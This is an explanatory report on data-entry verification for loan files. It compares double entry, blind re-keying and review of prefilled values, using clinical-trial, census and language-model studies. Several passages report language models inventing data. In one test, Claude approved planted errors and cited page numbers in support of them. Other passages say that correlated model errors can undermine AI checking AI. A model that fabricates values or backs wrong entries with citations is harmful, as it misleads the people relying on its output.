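| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

In these figures, double entry has about half the error rate of single entry, a much smaller difference than in the student experiments. But nearly all the papers reported the error rate of one project, and only eight included a comparison. Differences in what researchers count as an error or a field can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the gap between single and double entry. Projects that use double entry may also be more careful in other ways. The pooled rates are therefore a poor measure of how much double entry reduces errors, though they are a reasonable guide to how often people mistype data.

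The first row matters more to a lender than it may seem. Abstraction means finding the relevant facts in a patient's records and entering them, whereas ordinary data entry means copying from a form where each answer has its own place. Typing gross pay from an unfamiliar pay slip is somewhere between the two.

A person who re-keyed the 30,000 fields in the hypothetical loan files would get about 87 wrong at the single-entry rate and almost 2,000 wrong at the abstraction rate. Most of those errors would show up as mismatches with the software's value, so they would add more to the adjudicator's work than to the final error count. But comparing the two values would not reveal errors that the software had made too.

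Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, used double entry to look for errors in several databases at one medical centre and found error rates between 2.3% and 26.9%. Some errors came from mistakes in entering the data and others from misinterpreting the original documents.

### Is double entry worth the cost in a trial?

Trial offices have to pay for the second round of typing, and some researchers doubt it is worth the money. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008) call such control an avoidable cost.

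In a Greek survey of cancer screening, one data manager entered 730,194 values from 6,446 medical charts in four phases. Nobody typed the data a second time, although the study's title suggests a test of double entry. After each phase, computer filters picked out improbable values, such as a height below 140 cm, and staff compared 200 randomly chosen charts with the database. The study was "double-blind" in that the data manager and the checking units did not know about each other. A colleague then went through the confirmed errors with the data manager before the next phase. The error rate did not fall from one phase to the next. It was 28% higher in the last phase than in the first, though chance could explain this difference.

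Mauri and colleagues tested whether checks and feedback make a typist more accurate afterwards, which is a separate question from whether the checks find errors. Both of their checks, filters and a review of randomly chosen charts, did find some. The filters were more efficient for some fields. For example, 11 of the 416 ages they flagged were wrong, compared with 1 of 800 in the randomly chosen charts.

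The researchers also found more errors towards the end of the form, which had over 100 fields, and put this down to fatigue. In the first random check, 0.55% of the values in the fourth and fifth fields were wrong, compared with 3.64% in the 114th and 115th. The early fields held age and weight, while the late ones held age at marriage and at first intercourse, so part of the difference may be due to the questions rather than fatigue.

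For evidence on double entry, Mauri and colleagues rely on a 1992 comparison by Reynolds-Haertle and McBride, which used data from the CAST clinical trial. Mauri and colleagues say double entry did not significantly reduce the error rate in that comparison. Other researchers have cited the same paper as evidence that double entry is more accurate. Both descriptions would fit a reduction too small to be statistically significant, so the paper is weak evidence for either claim.

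Mauri and colleagues add that one data manager's errors are systematic and therefore easier to identify than those of two people. This may be true for a statistician who can look for odd patterns across thousands of charts, but it is less helpful to a lender deciding on one loan file.

A better argument against double entry is that the errors it removes may not change any conclusion. Vlaminck and colleagues examined this in four trials of albendazole, a deworming drug, in Brazil, Ethiopia, Laos and Tanzania. In each country, two clerks independently typed in laboratory counts of worm eggs in children's stool samples. When the two files differed, someone checked the paper forms. Of 28,980 entries, 201 (0.69%) were wrong. The rate was lowest in Brazil and Ethiopia, at 0.18%, and highest in Tanzania, at 1.38%, where many children had several infections and the clerks had more nonzero counts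 to type.

Correcting these errors never changed the estimated share of infected children by more than 1.1 percentage points, and it never changed whether the drug's efficacy was classified as satisfactory, doubtful or reduced. The largest effect was on the results for whipworm in Laos, where the drug reduced egg counts by 49.0% according to one clerk's file and by 40.5% according to the corrected file. Vlaminck and colleagues note that an error of about this size would matter in judging a new treatment, and recommend double entry because it took little time and money.

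For a lender, which decides on each applicant separately, the 201 wrong entries are more relevant than the unchanged conclusions.

The managers of a vaccine trial in the Philippines also considered dropping double entry after a year, because the errors seemed very minor. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates had taken six to seven months to settle and varied considerably between types of form. Rates were high on the forms for infant data, admissions and serious adverse events. The consortium kept double entry for the children in the core trial, but staff typed other participants' forms only once.

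Error rates can also vary greatly between sites. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that, among four study sites using double entry, typists' entries differed in 1.54% and 2.12% of values at two sites and in less than 0.03% at the other two. At the first two sites, the differences were concentrated in about 44% of participants' records, which averaged more than 30 differences each. This clustering points more to a recurring problem, perhaps with one form or clerk, than to scattered slips.

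After correction, the paper gives an error rate of 0% at all four sites, but that figure leaves out any shared errors.

Error rates also vary by type of field. Applied Clinical Trials' *clinical trial data integrity* describes a double-keyed trial with 124 participants in which 950 of 229,152 values (0.41%) were wrong, mainly in text fields. A lender might expect the same of employers' names and addresses, which are longer than most amounts and can be correctly spelled in more ways.

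### From typists to extraction software

In nearly all these studies a person made the first entry, and people and software tend to make different errors. A typist may swap two digits or skip a line, while software may put the net pay in the box for gross pay. The experiments don't settle whether a visual checker would find software's errors easier or harder to notice than a typist's. Re-keying might work better on extracted data than it did for students who typed everything twice, because a person and a program are less likely to make the same mistake. In the scanner study, people and software read the same forms, but most of the fields were tick boxes.

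The students who checked data with planted errors also knew there were errors to find, because the researchers had asked them to locate and correct them. A reviewer whose software gets 99 out of 100 fields right has less reason to expect an error in the next field, and may check less carefully than the students did.

The evidence that visual checking does much worse than double entry comes from students. Kawado's study used professionals but compared double entry with reading aloud, so it doesn't show how well experienced staff check by eye. Skilled verifiers of American death certificates caught 69% of errors when they could see the first coder's answer. A lender's staff may be equally practised, but they check files all day, while the students in the 2011 poster worked for a single 90-minute session in a quiet room.

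Those students also had to look back and forth between a sheet of paper and a spreadsheet, which makes it easy to lose one's place. Extraction software usually shows the document next to the form, which could make visual checking more accurate than it was in Las Vegas. It would probably improve double entry less, because double entry there was already close to perfect.

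## Why does blind re-keying catch errors, and when does it fail?

Double entry can leave almost no errors even when the second reader is no more accurate than the first, as long as the two make different mistakes. A wrong value survives only if both readers enter it, or if the adjudicator resolves a disagreement wrongly.

### A formula for each protocol

For blind re-keying, the residual error rate depends on four quantities:

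- m is the machine's error rate, the share of fields that the software gets wrong.
- h is the typist's error rate on fields that the software got right.
- c is the chance that, when the software is wrong, the typist enters the same wrong value.
- a is the adjudicator's error rate, the share of differing fields that she settles wrongly.

residual error rate after blind re-keying = mc + [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)h]a

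The first term, mc, is the share of fields where the typist repeats the software's error. The square brackets hold the share of fields that go to adjudication: the software's errors that the typist doesn't repeat, plus the typist's errors on fields the software got right. Multiplying by a gives the share that the adjudicator gets wrong.

For confirm-or-correct review, the earlier formula still holds, with m in place of p, d for the detection rate and f for the false-correction rate:

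residual error rate after review = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f

In the hypothetical loan files, the software gets 1% of 30,000 fields wrong, h is 0.5%, c is 10% and a is 2%. The typist's error rate, h, is a little above the 0.29% that Garza and colleagues found for single entry, to allow for unfamiliar pay slips. The reviewer in this example detects 50% of errors, which is the Swedish rule of thumb, and never changes a right value to a wrong one.

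| | Fields |
|---|---|
| Software wrong, typist enters the same wrong value | 30 |
| Software wrong, entries differ | 270 |
| Software right, typist wrong | about 148 |
| Sent to adjudication (270 + 148) | about 418 |
| Settled wrongly by the adjudicator | about 8 |
| **Wrong after blind re-keying (30 + 8)** | **about 38** |
| **Wrong after review** | **150** |

To match re-keying, the reviewer would have to catch about 87% of the errors. The skilled verifiers of American death certificates caught 69%, a rate that would leave 93 wrong values here. The comparison also favors review by assuming that the reviewer makes no false corrections. If she made just one right value in a thousand wrong, she would add about 30 errors and would then need to catch 97% of the software's errors to match re-keying.

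The typist's accuracy has little effect on the final data. If her error rate doubles to 1%, the adjudicator has to check another 148 fields, but only about three more wrong values remain at the end.

### How the result depends on shared errors

Changing c has a much larger effect. The table keeps everything else as before.

| Chance that the typist repeats the software's error (c) | Wrong values after blind re-keying | Detection rate that review needs to match it |
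|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 97% |
| 10% | 38 | 87% |
| 25% | 82 | 73% |
| 50% | 156 | 48% |

Each extra percentage point of c leaves about three more wrong values. When c is about 48%, re-keying takes more work than review and is no better than a reviewer who misses half the errors.

If the typist's errors were independent of the software's, c would be below 0.5%, because she would mistype only one in 200 of the fields the software got wrong and would not always enter the same wrong value. Setting c at 10% therefore already assumes that a person is at least 20 times as likely to get a field wrong if the software misread it as she is with an ordinary field.

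The British test that Lyberg cites, in which 0.7% to 1.8% of agreed occupation codes were wrong, allows a rough guess at whether 10% is realistic. If the coders made errors at the 10% to 20% rate that he calls common for occupation, between 4% and 18% of their errors were shared. The guess is loose, because Lyberg doesn't give the error rate in that test and a single expert judged the agreed codes. The test also involved two people doing a task that needs judgement. The 0.7% to 1.8% range doesn't carry over to loan files, because the software gets only 1% of fields wrong there and shared errors can't exceed that.

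The ultrasound study by Li and colleagues gives an upper limit on how often a person would repeat a machine's errors. The research assistant got 1.6% of the fields wrong and the best model about 14%, so even if every one of her errors had matched one of the model's, she would have repeated only about 11% of the model's errors. The true figure is probably far lower, because the two mostly failed in different places. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of fields with a fixed list of categories. In those last two types it had trouble with negation and medical terms, whereas the assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine.

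Li and colleagues call these patterns complementary, but their examples partly overlap. The assistant's typical mistake, failing to split a measurement across its boxes, was also one of the model's main errors on numbers. A fiddly entry rule can cause both people and programs to make mistakes. The 11% limit also depends on the model making almost nine times as many errors as the assistant. Better software makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be on items that people also find hard.

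A lender can't work out c from its record of mismatches. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* reports on a survey in which health staff typed in all the questionnaires and a technical team also read them with optical software. At the first comparison, after a tenth of the sample, 2.67% of answers differed, and the team corrected these from the paper forms. That figure combines the typists' errors with the software's and leaves out every answer that both got wrong. The Danish scanner study by Paulsen and colleagues has the same gap.

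To measure shared errors, someone has to check fields where the typist and the software agree. In the loan files, about one agreed field in a thousand is wrong, so a random sample of 10,000 agreed fields would contain about ten errors. The lender could find more by concentrating on poor scans and fields that people often misunderstand.

### Where shared errors come from

Blind re-keying can miss errors caused by a bad image, because the typist may misread it the same way the software did. If a fold in the invented pay slip runs through the 3 in 4,350.00, both may read an 8. If the 3 is printed clearly and the software still misreads it, nothing on the page would lead the typist to the same error.

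Others arise because a payslip contains more than one plausible answer. If the form asks only for "monthly income", the software and the typist may both enter the net pay of 3,349.50, having read the digits correctly. The same happens when the lender's instructions don't say whether to include commission, or when a pay date of 03/07/2026 could mean 3 July or 7 March. More care by the typist wouldn't prevent these errors, because she and the software are both recording something other than what the lender meant to ask for.

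New instructions can cause shared errors too. Lyberg notes that Swedish census offices issued extra coding instructions throughout a census as new cases came up, and that less diligent coders might be slow to learn them. A lender that changes its overtime rule has the same problem if the typists still follow the old rule and the software's written instructions still contain it.

The screen can also create shared errors. Suppose that, to save time, the lender shows the typist only a small strip of the pay slip around the place where the software found its value. If the software took the net pay by mistake, the strip shows the net pay, and the typist copies it into the box for gross pay. Even though the software's answer is hidden from her, the strip limits her to the place where the software found it. To catch such errors, she needs the whole page, and perhaps the whole file, in case the software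 used last year's slip.

Re-keying should be very good at catching invented values. If the employer's name is unreadable and a vision-language model fills in a plausible one, a typist has no reason to guess the same name. She will leave the box empty or make a different guess, and the program will flag the field. A reviewer who sees only the plausible name in the box has much less reason to suspect an error.

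The rate could therefore differ widely between fields even though it averages 10%. Suppose that 60 of the 300 errors are in ambiguous or badly scanned fields, where the typist repeats 45% of them, and the other 240 are in clear fields, where she repeats just over 1%. The total is still 30 shared errors, but 27 of them are in the difficult fields. Hiring another typist would remove few of those 27, whereas a clearer instruction or a new scan might remove many.

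The Swedish census office took a similar approach to occupations. After 1970 it merged some categories, such as chemists and physicists, because people's answers were too vague to tell them apart. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in the 1970 census to almost 8% in 1975, although the later coders also had fewer items to handle. Lyberg thought coders could have avoided many of the 1970 errors by using the "non-specified" codes more often. Managers had discouraged this because they feared too many unspecified answers. A lender could give its typists a "can't tell" key. If a typist presses it where the software has guessed, the entries differ, and someone looks at the field.

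Neither protocol is designed to catch an error in the document itself. Lyberg gives the example of a dentist who describes himself on a census form as a brain surgeon. The correct code is the number for brain surgeon, and a coder who assigns the number for dentist has made an error. If an employer prints the wrong salary, or an applicant alters the slip, the typist and the software will both copy the false amount, the entries will match, and the formulas will count the value as right. To catch the error, the lender has to compare the slip with something else, such as the salary payments on a bank statement.

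### The adjudicator sees the machine's answer

Blind re-keying stops being blind when the two entries differ. An adjudicator usually sees both values, so for those fields she sees the machine's answer before deciding what the document says, as she would in confirm-or-correct review. *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories*, from the genealogy organisation FamilySearch, calls this step arbitration and describes it as essential before a record can be published. FamilySearch's arbitrators choose between two volunteers' entries. In 2013, nearly four million images were waiting for arbitration, and a long queue gives an adjudicator a reason to decide quickly.

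The software's overall accuracy is also a tempting but bad reason for her to favour it. It is right in 99% of all 30,000 fields, but wrong in 270 of the 418 that reach her, or about 65%. If she always sided with the software, all 300 of its errors would remain and the typing would have been wasted. If she missed half of the software's errors that reached her, as the Swedish verifiers did with their colleagues' codes, about 168 wrong values would remain, more than after confirm-or-correct review. She is unlikely to do that badly, because she knows that the entries differ and has a second value to consider.

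The 2% error rate in the example is an assumption. At 10%, re-keying would leave about 72 wrong values instead of 38, and at about 29% it would do no better than the reviewer who misses half the errors.

Sometimes both entries are wrong in different ways. The software may have 4,850.00 and the typist 4,530.00 where the slip has 4,350.00. An adjudicator who can only choose between the two entries will record an error, so her screen also needs an empty box where she can type the value from the slip.

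Hiding which entry came from the software, and varying the order of the two entries, would at least prevent her from favoring the software's entry because of its reputation. The lender could also ask her to read the field from the document before showing her either entry. Census offices went further by having the third coder work blind too and using the code that the majority chose.

Lyberg wanted the coders to be of roughly equal ability because two poor coders can outvote a good one. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders harmed good ones' results and concluded that they did not, but Lyberg thought it must still happen occasionally. In loan processing, the third reader may misread a blurred digit the same way the software did, and together they would outvote the typist who read it correctly.

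### Can a second model replace the typist?

A lender could have a second model extract the same fields from the same document and send only the differences to a person. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) makes a good argument for using a different model instead of asking the first one to check itself. A model that has given a wrong answer is already committed to it, so even a well-calibrated model can't detect its own errors by introspection. The paper measures how surprising the first model's answer is to a second model, and treats high surprise as a sign of a likely error. Passing questions to the second model only when surprise was high closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models, without anyone having to supply correct answers.

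The formula for re-keying also applies to two models, with the second model's error rates in place of the typist's. The new value of c has two parts: the chance that the second model is also wrong when the first is, and the chance that it then gives the same wrong value. Most of the research measures only the second part.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

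Multiple-choice questions allow only a few wrong answers. A pay slip also has only a few tempting ones, such as net pay, basic pay and the total for the year, so the results may apply fairly well to errors of choosing the wrong line. They apply less well to misread digits, because a misread amount could in principle be any number.

If the second model fails on half the fields that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong value in 60% of those failures, then c is 30%. With the adjudicator and the second model's other errors as before, about 97 wrong values remain in the loan files, compared with 38 with the typist and 150 after review. The 50% failure rate is invented, and a lender would need to measure it on its own documents.

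More recent evidence gives little reason to expect the problem to go away. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper concludes that reliability gains have to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus.

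That conclusion applies to voting, and the paper's figures are more encouraging for a lender that uses disagreement to decide what a person should check. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so for about 83% of its errors, at least one other model had the right answer and therefore disagreed with it. An adjudicator who has the document can use that disagreement even when the correct model would be outvoted. However, running 15 models would produce a great many disagreements, and any single second model would expose fewer of the errors.

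The choice of second model makes a large difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests pairs of models on difficult science questions. It measures how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions at least one of them got wrong. In four example pairs, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. For the typist and the software in the loan files, it would be about 7% (30 of 448 fields). Some pairs of models may therefore share errors as rarely as the typist and the software did, and others far more often.

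Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. But a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and likewise found that their mistakes became more similar as ability rose. If a lender upgrades both models and halves the first one's error rate, but c doubles from 10% to 20%, the number of shared errors stays at 30.

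People seem to differ from one another more than models do. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people and models picked sentences from texts. Of 14 sentences, two people had about 4.1 in common, while one pair of models had about 8.7. That pair was an extreme case, but the average pair of models still agreed about two and a half times as much as two people did, after adjusting for the sentences' positions. Pairs of the smallest models agreed no more than people did. Choosing sentences is a matter of taste, so the study can't show how often models make the same errors on printed amounts.

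A weaker second reader that differs from the first may therefore be better than a strong, similar one. Suppose a weak model makes errors on 5% of the fields that the first model gets right, but repeats only 10% of the first model's errors. About 65 wrong values would remain, compared with 97 for the stronger second model above, but the adjudicator would have about 1,750 fields to settle. An older character recognition program might suit this role because it is less likely to replace printed text with more probable words. However, a weak reader may also fail on more of the difficult fields.

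Blind re-keying accepts a field when the two entries match. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) warns against relying on agreement between two models in this way. Disagreement between them helps build a queue of cases for people to check, but agreement "cannot close a case", because both models may share an error or lack the same source. The study dealt with medical and legal claims on websites, which take more judgement than a printed salary, so for a lender the warning applies most strongly to ambiguous fields.

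Shared errors also distort measurements of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for judging others, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because shared errors counted as correct. A lender that estimates its software's error rate by comparing the output with a second model's will likewise miss the errors the two share.

### When the second model sees the first answer

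A lender might instead give the second model the completed form and ask it to find the errors, which is confirm-or-correct review with a model as the reviewer. In one small test of this, reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted errors in data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and planning policy. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to compare the data carefully with the documents, and it caught 2 of 39 errors (5%).

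The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. The researchers also entered the same policy objective for every document, and the model approved it for all seven documents where it was wrong. The model did not flag whole columns and rows that they had swapped, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. It caught one of the four random sentences they inserted. A person who relied on its page references would have been worse off than with no check.

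The same model had earlier extracted data from the same ten documents without being given the values, and it got every publication year right. A program comparing those years with the planted ones would have flagged all ten false dates. This suggests that a second model should extract the values itself and leave the comparison to a program. But the model extracted data from one document at a time and reviewed it in batches of five, so the batching may also have made the review harder.

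Blind extraction would not have helped with the more complex items, such as each policy's strengths and weaknesses. The model extracted these with less than 16% accuracy, so a person would still have had to review nearly all of them after a comparison.

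## What do reviewers miss when values are already filled in?

It is hard to say how many errors a reviewer catches in a table that a model has filled in, because most studies don't count the model's errors before and after the review. They compare the finished data with data that people produced without a model, and the finished data can be better even if the reviewer missed many errors.

### Claude fills in the table and a person checks it

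Much of the direct evidence comes from systematic reviews, which bring together all the studies on a medical question. In a step called data extraction, the review team copies facts such as the results and the number of patients in each group from each article into a table. Some items need a calculation and some aren't in the article, so the work is closer to finding gross pay on an unfamiliar pay slip than to typing answers from a questionnaire.

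*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six reviews already under way. For each of 63 studies, one team had a version of Claude extract the data and a person verify the output, while another team worked without a model. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had used Claude then compared the two teams' tables, which held 9,341 items.

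| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. On these errors the two teams were about equal. Claude's team made somewhat fewer errors overall and saved 41 minutes per study, about a third of the time. (The median times come from Gartlehner's talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2025).)

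Both teams used confirm-or-correct review. In the people-only team, one person extracted the data and a colleague checked it for accuracy and completeness, according to an earlier version of *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024). The study therefore compared a model with a person as the source of the first values. Although the result looks good for confirm-or-correct review, neither team extracted the data a second time without seeing the first values, so it doesn't show how reviewing prefilled values compares with blind re-keying.

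The two-point difference in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Gartlehner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 90.4% to 91.6% for the machine-assisted team's accuracy, which matches what you get by treating all 9,341 items as independent. But the items came from only 63 articles, and one badly written article can cause several related errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. An earlier version of *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a model can improve accuracy, while the journal article claims only that it may offer a viable and more efficient alternative.

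Error rates varied far more with the subject of the review than with who filled in the table. In Gartlehner's preliminary results, the people-only team got 6.5% of items wrong in a review of mental health programmes and 15.4% in one on bereavement care, while the team using Claude got 5.5% and 13.6% wrong. Time savings also varied. In a review of nerve blocks after heart and lung surgery, the team using Claude was slower, taking 85 minutes per study compared with 60 for the people-only team.

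### How many of the model's errors survived the check?

After a person checked Claude's output, about 840 of the 9,341 items were still wrong or missing, and about 230 of these errors were major. The published results don't show how many errors Claude had made before the check, so they don't show what share the reviewer caught.

Very different checking could produce the same final figures. The table gives hypothetical starting points that would all lead to the study's results, assuming nobody changed a correct value to a wrong one.

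| First values from | Wrong before the check | Share of errors caught | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 22% | 50% | 11% |
| Claude, checked equally well | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude, checked much less well | 12% | 25% | 9% |

In the last row, the checker catches only a quarter of the errors, but the checked table is still better than the one people made. Machine-assisted extraction can therefore compare well even when checkers miss most of the errors. Lyberg's advice to have the stronger group code and the weaker group verify was based on the same arithmetic.

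An earlier test by Gartlehner's group gives only a rough idea of how accurate the first values might have been. Claude extracted 160 items from ten drug trials and got six wrong, or 3.7%. One error was major, because Claude had made up data for a treatment group. The real reviews were probably harder, because these trials were well reported and the researchers had carefully tuned their instructions to Claude.

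When the researchers in that test ran the same instructions on the same articles four weeks later, the error rate was similar, at 3.1%, but all but one of the errors were in different items. A reviewer who focuses on the items that were wrong last time may therefore miss the new errors.

Claude's output revealed 21 minor errors among the 160 items in the human-extracted reference data, such as a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 instead of 11.1. Such errors are one reason replacing the first human reader can help, even if the second reader is no more careful than before.

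The count of 840 may also be too low, because it may leave out errors that both teams made, as in the Danish questionnaire study. The adjudicators went back to the article when the two tables differed. The tables disagreed on 22.8% of items, and the two teams' error rates add up to 20.0%, so the disagreements could account for every error the study counted.

Older studies compared the two protocols for data extraction done entirely by people. Gartlehner's 2025 talk gives ranges from four papers. The error rate was 34% to 36% for one person working alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the first one's data, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted the data independently. Verification thus removed roughly 30% to 55% of the errors, close to the Swedish census results. Independent extraction did better, though the two ranges meet at 16%. The ranges come from different studies that counted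 errors differently, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently.

The invented table shows why a lender should ask who would make fewer errors on a given field. In the hypothetical loan files, a reviewer who catches half of the software's errors leaves 150 wrong values. A typist working without the software at an error rate of 0.5% would also leave 150, so pre-filling the values would save time but not improve accuracy. At the much higher error rate for abstraction from medical records, people working without the software would leave almost 2,000 wrong values, and even a careless check of the software's values would be a large improvement.

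### Clinicians correcting patient records

In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested roughly the abstraction case at a hospital group in New York. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each collected data on 20 patients with bowel disease. They searched the records themselves for ten patients, and for the other ten they reviewed and corrected values from MedGemma, Google's open model, on a screen that listed the notes behind each value.

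The clinicians got 185 of 207 values right (89%) when they could see the model's values, and 142 (68%) when they could not. With the values shown, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

This result doesn't show whether the clinicians corrected many of the model's errors or hardly any. Neuse and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.3% for the model alone, close to the 68% for people alone and well below the 89% they reached together. But the 69.3% is an average over 12 variables, including three for which the model produced no values and scored zero. On the other nine, its average accuracy was about 92%. The clinicians' score covers a somewhat different set of variables, since the researchers left out those that were missing or very rare.

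The gain was probably this large mainly because a patient's file is hard to search by hand. A typical patient had 279 notes of about 1,500 characters each, around 400,000 characters in total, which nobody can read in 9.4 minutes. The model had gone through the notes, and it helped most with variables spread over several of them. People did about equally well with and without it on facts that are prominent in the record.

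A lender can expect something similar. Most fields on a pay slip are prominent, so prefilled values should save time without making the data much more accurate. They might help more with six months of bank statements, where a reviewer has to find every salary payment among hundreds of lines.

The study was small and treated one clinician's reading of each file as correct. When independent raters agreed with each other, the clinician agreed with them only 81% of the time. Some of the 22 values counted as wrong in the assisted data, and some of the 65 in the manual data, may therefore have been defensible.

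*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes an even smaller pilot, with a smaller gain. Two medical researchers extracted data from trial publications, each with the help of a model called LEADS for half of the tasks. Their accuracy was 0.85 with the model's values and 0.80 without, and the average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. The researchers said the values needed checking but helped them find the right place in the article.

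Some review teams report how often they changed the model's data. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, Microsoft's Copilot extracted the data first, and two researchers then verified it one after the other. They amended the data for 43 of 76 publications, mostly to make descriptions consistent or to calculate figures that the articles didn't state. This shows that people do edit prefilled values, but not what they missed, since a log of changes contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

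Two newer trials could give better answers. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the published plan for a randomised trial whose comparison group is double extraction by people. The trial therefore comes closer to comparing prefilled values with blind re-keying.

The other plan, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), repeats the design of Gartlehner's study with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 trials of treatments for children. A person again verifies the data in both teams, and the adjudicator again looks only at items where the teams differ. However, the researchers will also compare some of the model's unverified output with the reference answers, to test whether the model can find its own errors. They could use the same data to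 count how many of the model's errors the human verifier caught, but their planned outcomes don't include that count.

### Blanks, inventions and defaults

The errors that remain after a check give some clues about what reviewers overlook. In Gartlehner's study they were of these types, as a share of all items:

| Type of error | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
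| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

More than half of the surviving errors were blanks or gaps where the article had the information. This seems to conflict with common design advice. In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) describe software that turns maintenance flowcharts into data. They argue that such software should leave out whatever it is unsure of, because people notice missing information more easily than a plausible wrong value. Their own system, which follows this principle, finds only 54.6% of the connections between boxes in a flowchart, but 85.5% of those it draws are right.

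Gil de Avalle and colleagues take this claim from earlier research on automation bias and didn't test it on reviewers. They also report from that research that training reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs but does little against omissions, which doesn't suggest that omissions are easy to deal with. Gartlehner's figures don't refute the advice either, because the first extraction may have contained far more blanks than wrong values. The verifiers could have caught most of the blanks and still left 5.5%.

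How easily a reviewer notices a missing value probably depends on the field. Every pay slip shows gross pay, so an empty gross pay box is an obvious gap. Many pay slips have no commission, so the reviewer has to read through the slip to find out whether an empty commission box is wrong.

Rejecting an invented value takes more checking than correcting a misread one, because the reviewer has to search the whole page to confirm that the value isn't there, rather than look in a single place. Models also seem more likely to invent a value when the document doesn't report the item. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false, and that false answers were more frequent for items that the article did not report.

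The table suggests that the team checking Claude's work left slightly more fabricated items in the data than the people-only team did, about 75 against 47. That difference may not be real, because the two versions of the paper differ on which team had the better positive predictive value, a measure that falls when people enter data that the source doesn't contain. The machine-assisted team's figure is slightly higher in the journal article but lower in the earlier version. The people-only team had "fabricated" items too, so the label must cover human mistakes as well as a model's inventions.

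Default values are another kind of error that looks harmless. For the review *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a language model drafted records about research papers and the researchers verified them. A second check of 372 values in 31 records found 19 errors, all in one field. The software had entered "mixed" as the origin of the data, but the papers described 15 datasets as made by people and 4 as generated by AI. "Mixed" is a sensible answer for many papers, so no single record would have looked odd. The researchers name "a fluent but unsupported value" as the specific risk of having a model write the draft.

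A loan form could have the same problem if the software entered "monthly" whenever it couldn't tell how often an employer pays. The entry would be right for most applicants, but someone paid every four weeks receives 13 payments a year instead of 12, so the lender would understate her annual income by about 8%. Checking that one field across many files would expose the pattern much faster than checking all the fields in one file. The same researchers found two more patterns this way. The model tended to repeat a paper's description of itself, such as "real-world dataset", where the coding rules called for something else, and it failed to apply the rule for studies that used many datasets.

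### Anchoring, skimming or trust?

There are three common explanations for why people accept a wrong value they could have corrected. They may be anchored by it, meaning that seeing the value biases their reading of the document towards it. They may read less of the document because the field is already filled in. Or they may trust the system that filled it in. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Hiding the value would prevent anchoring, while reviewers who read too little need time and a reason to look, and those who trust the system too much need to know its error rate.

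People overlooked errors long before software filled in the forms, so trust in software can't fully explain why reviewers miss them. Swedish census verifiers overlooked their colleagues' errors, and the visual checkers in Las Vegas left errors in the file even though the researchers had told them to look for errors.

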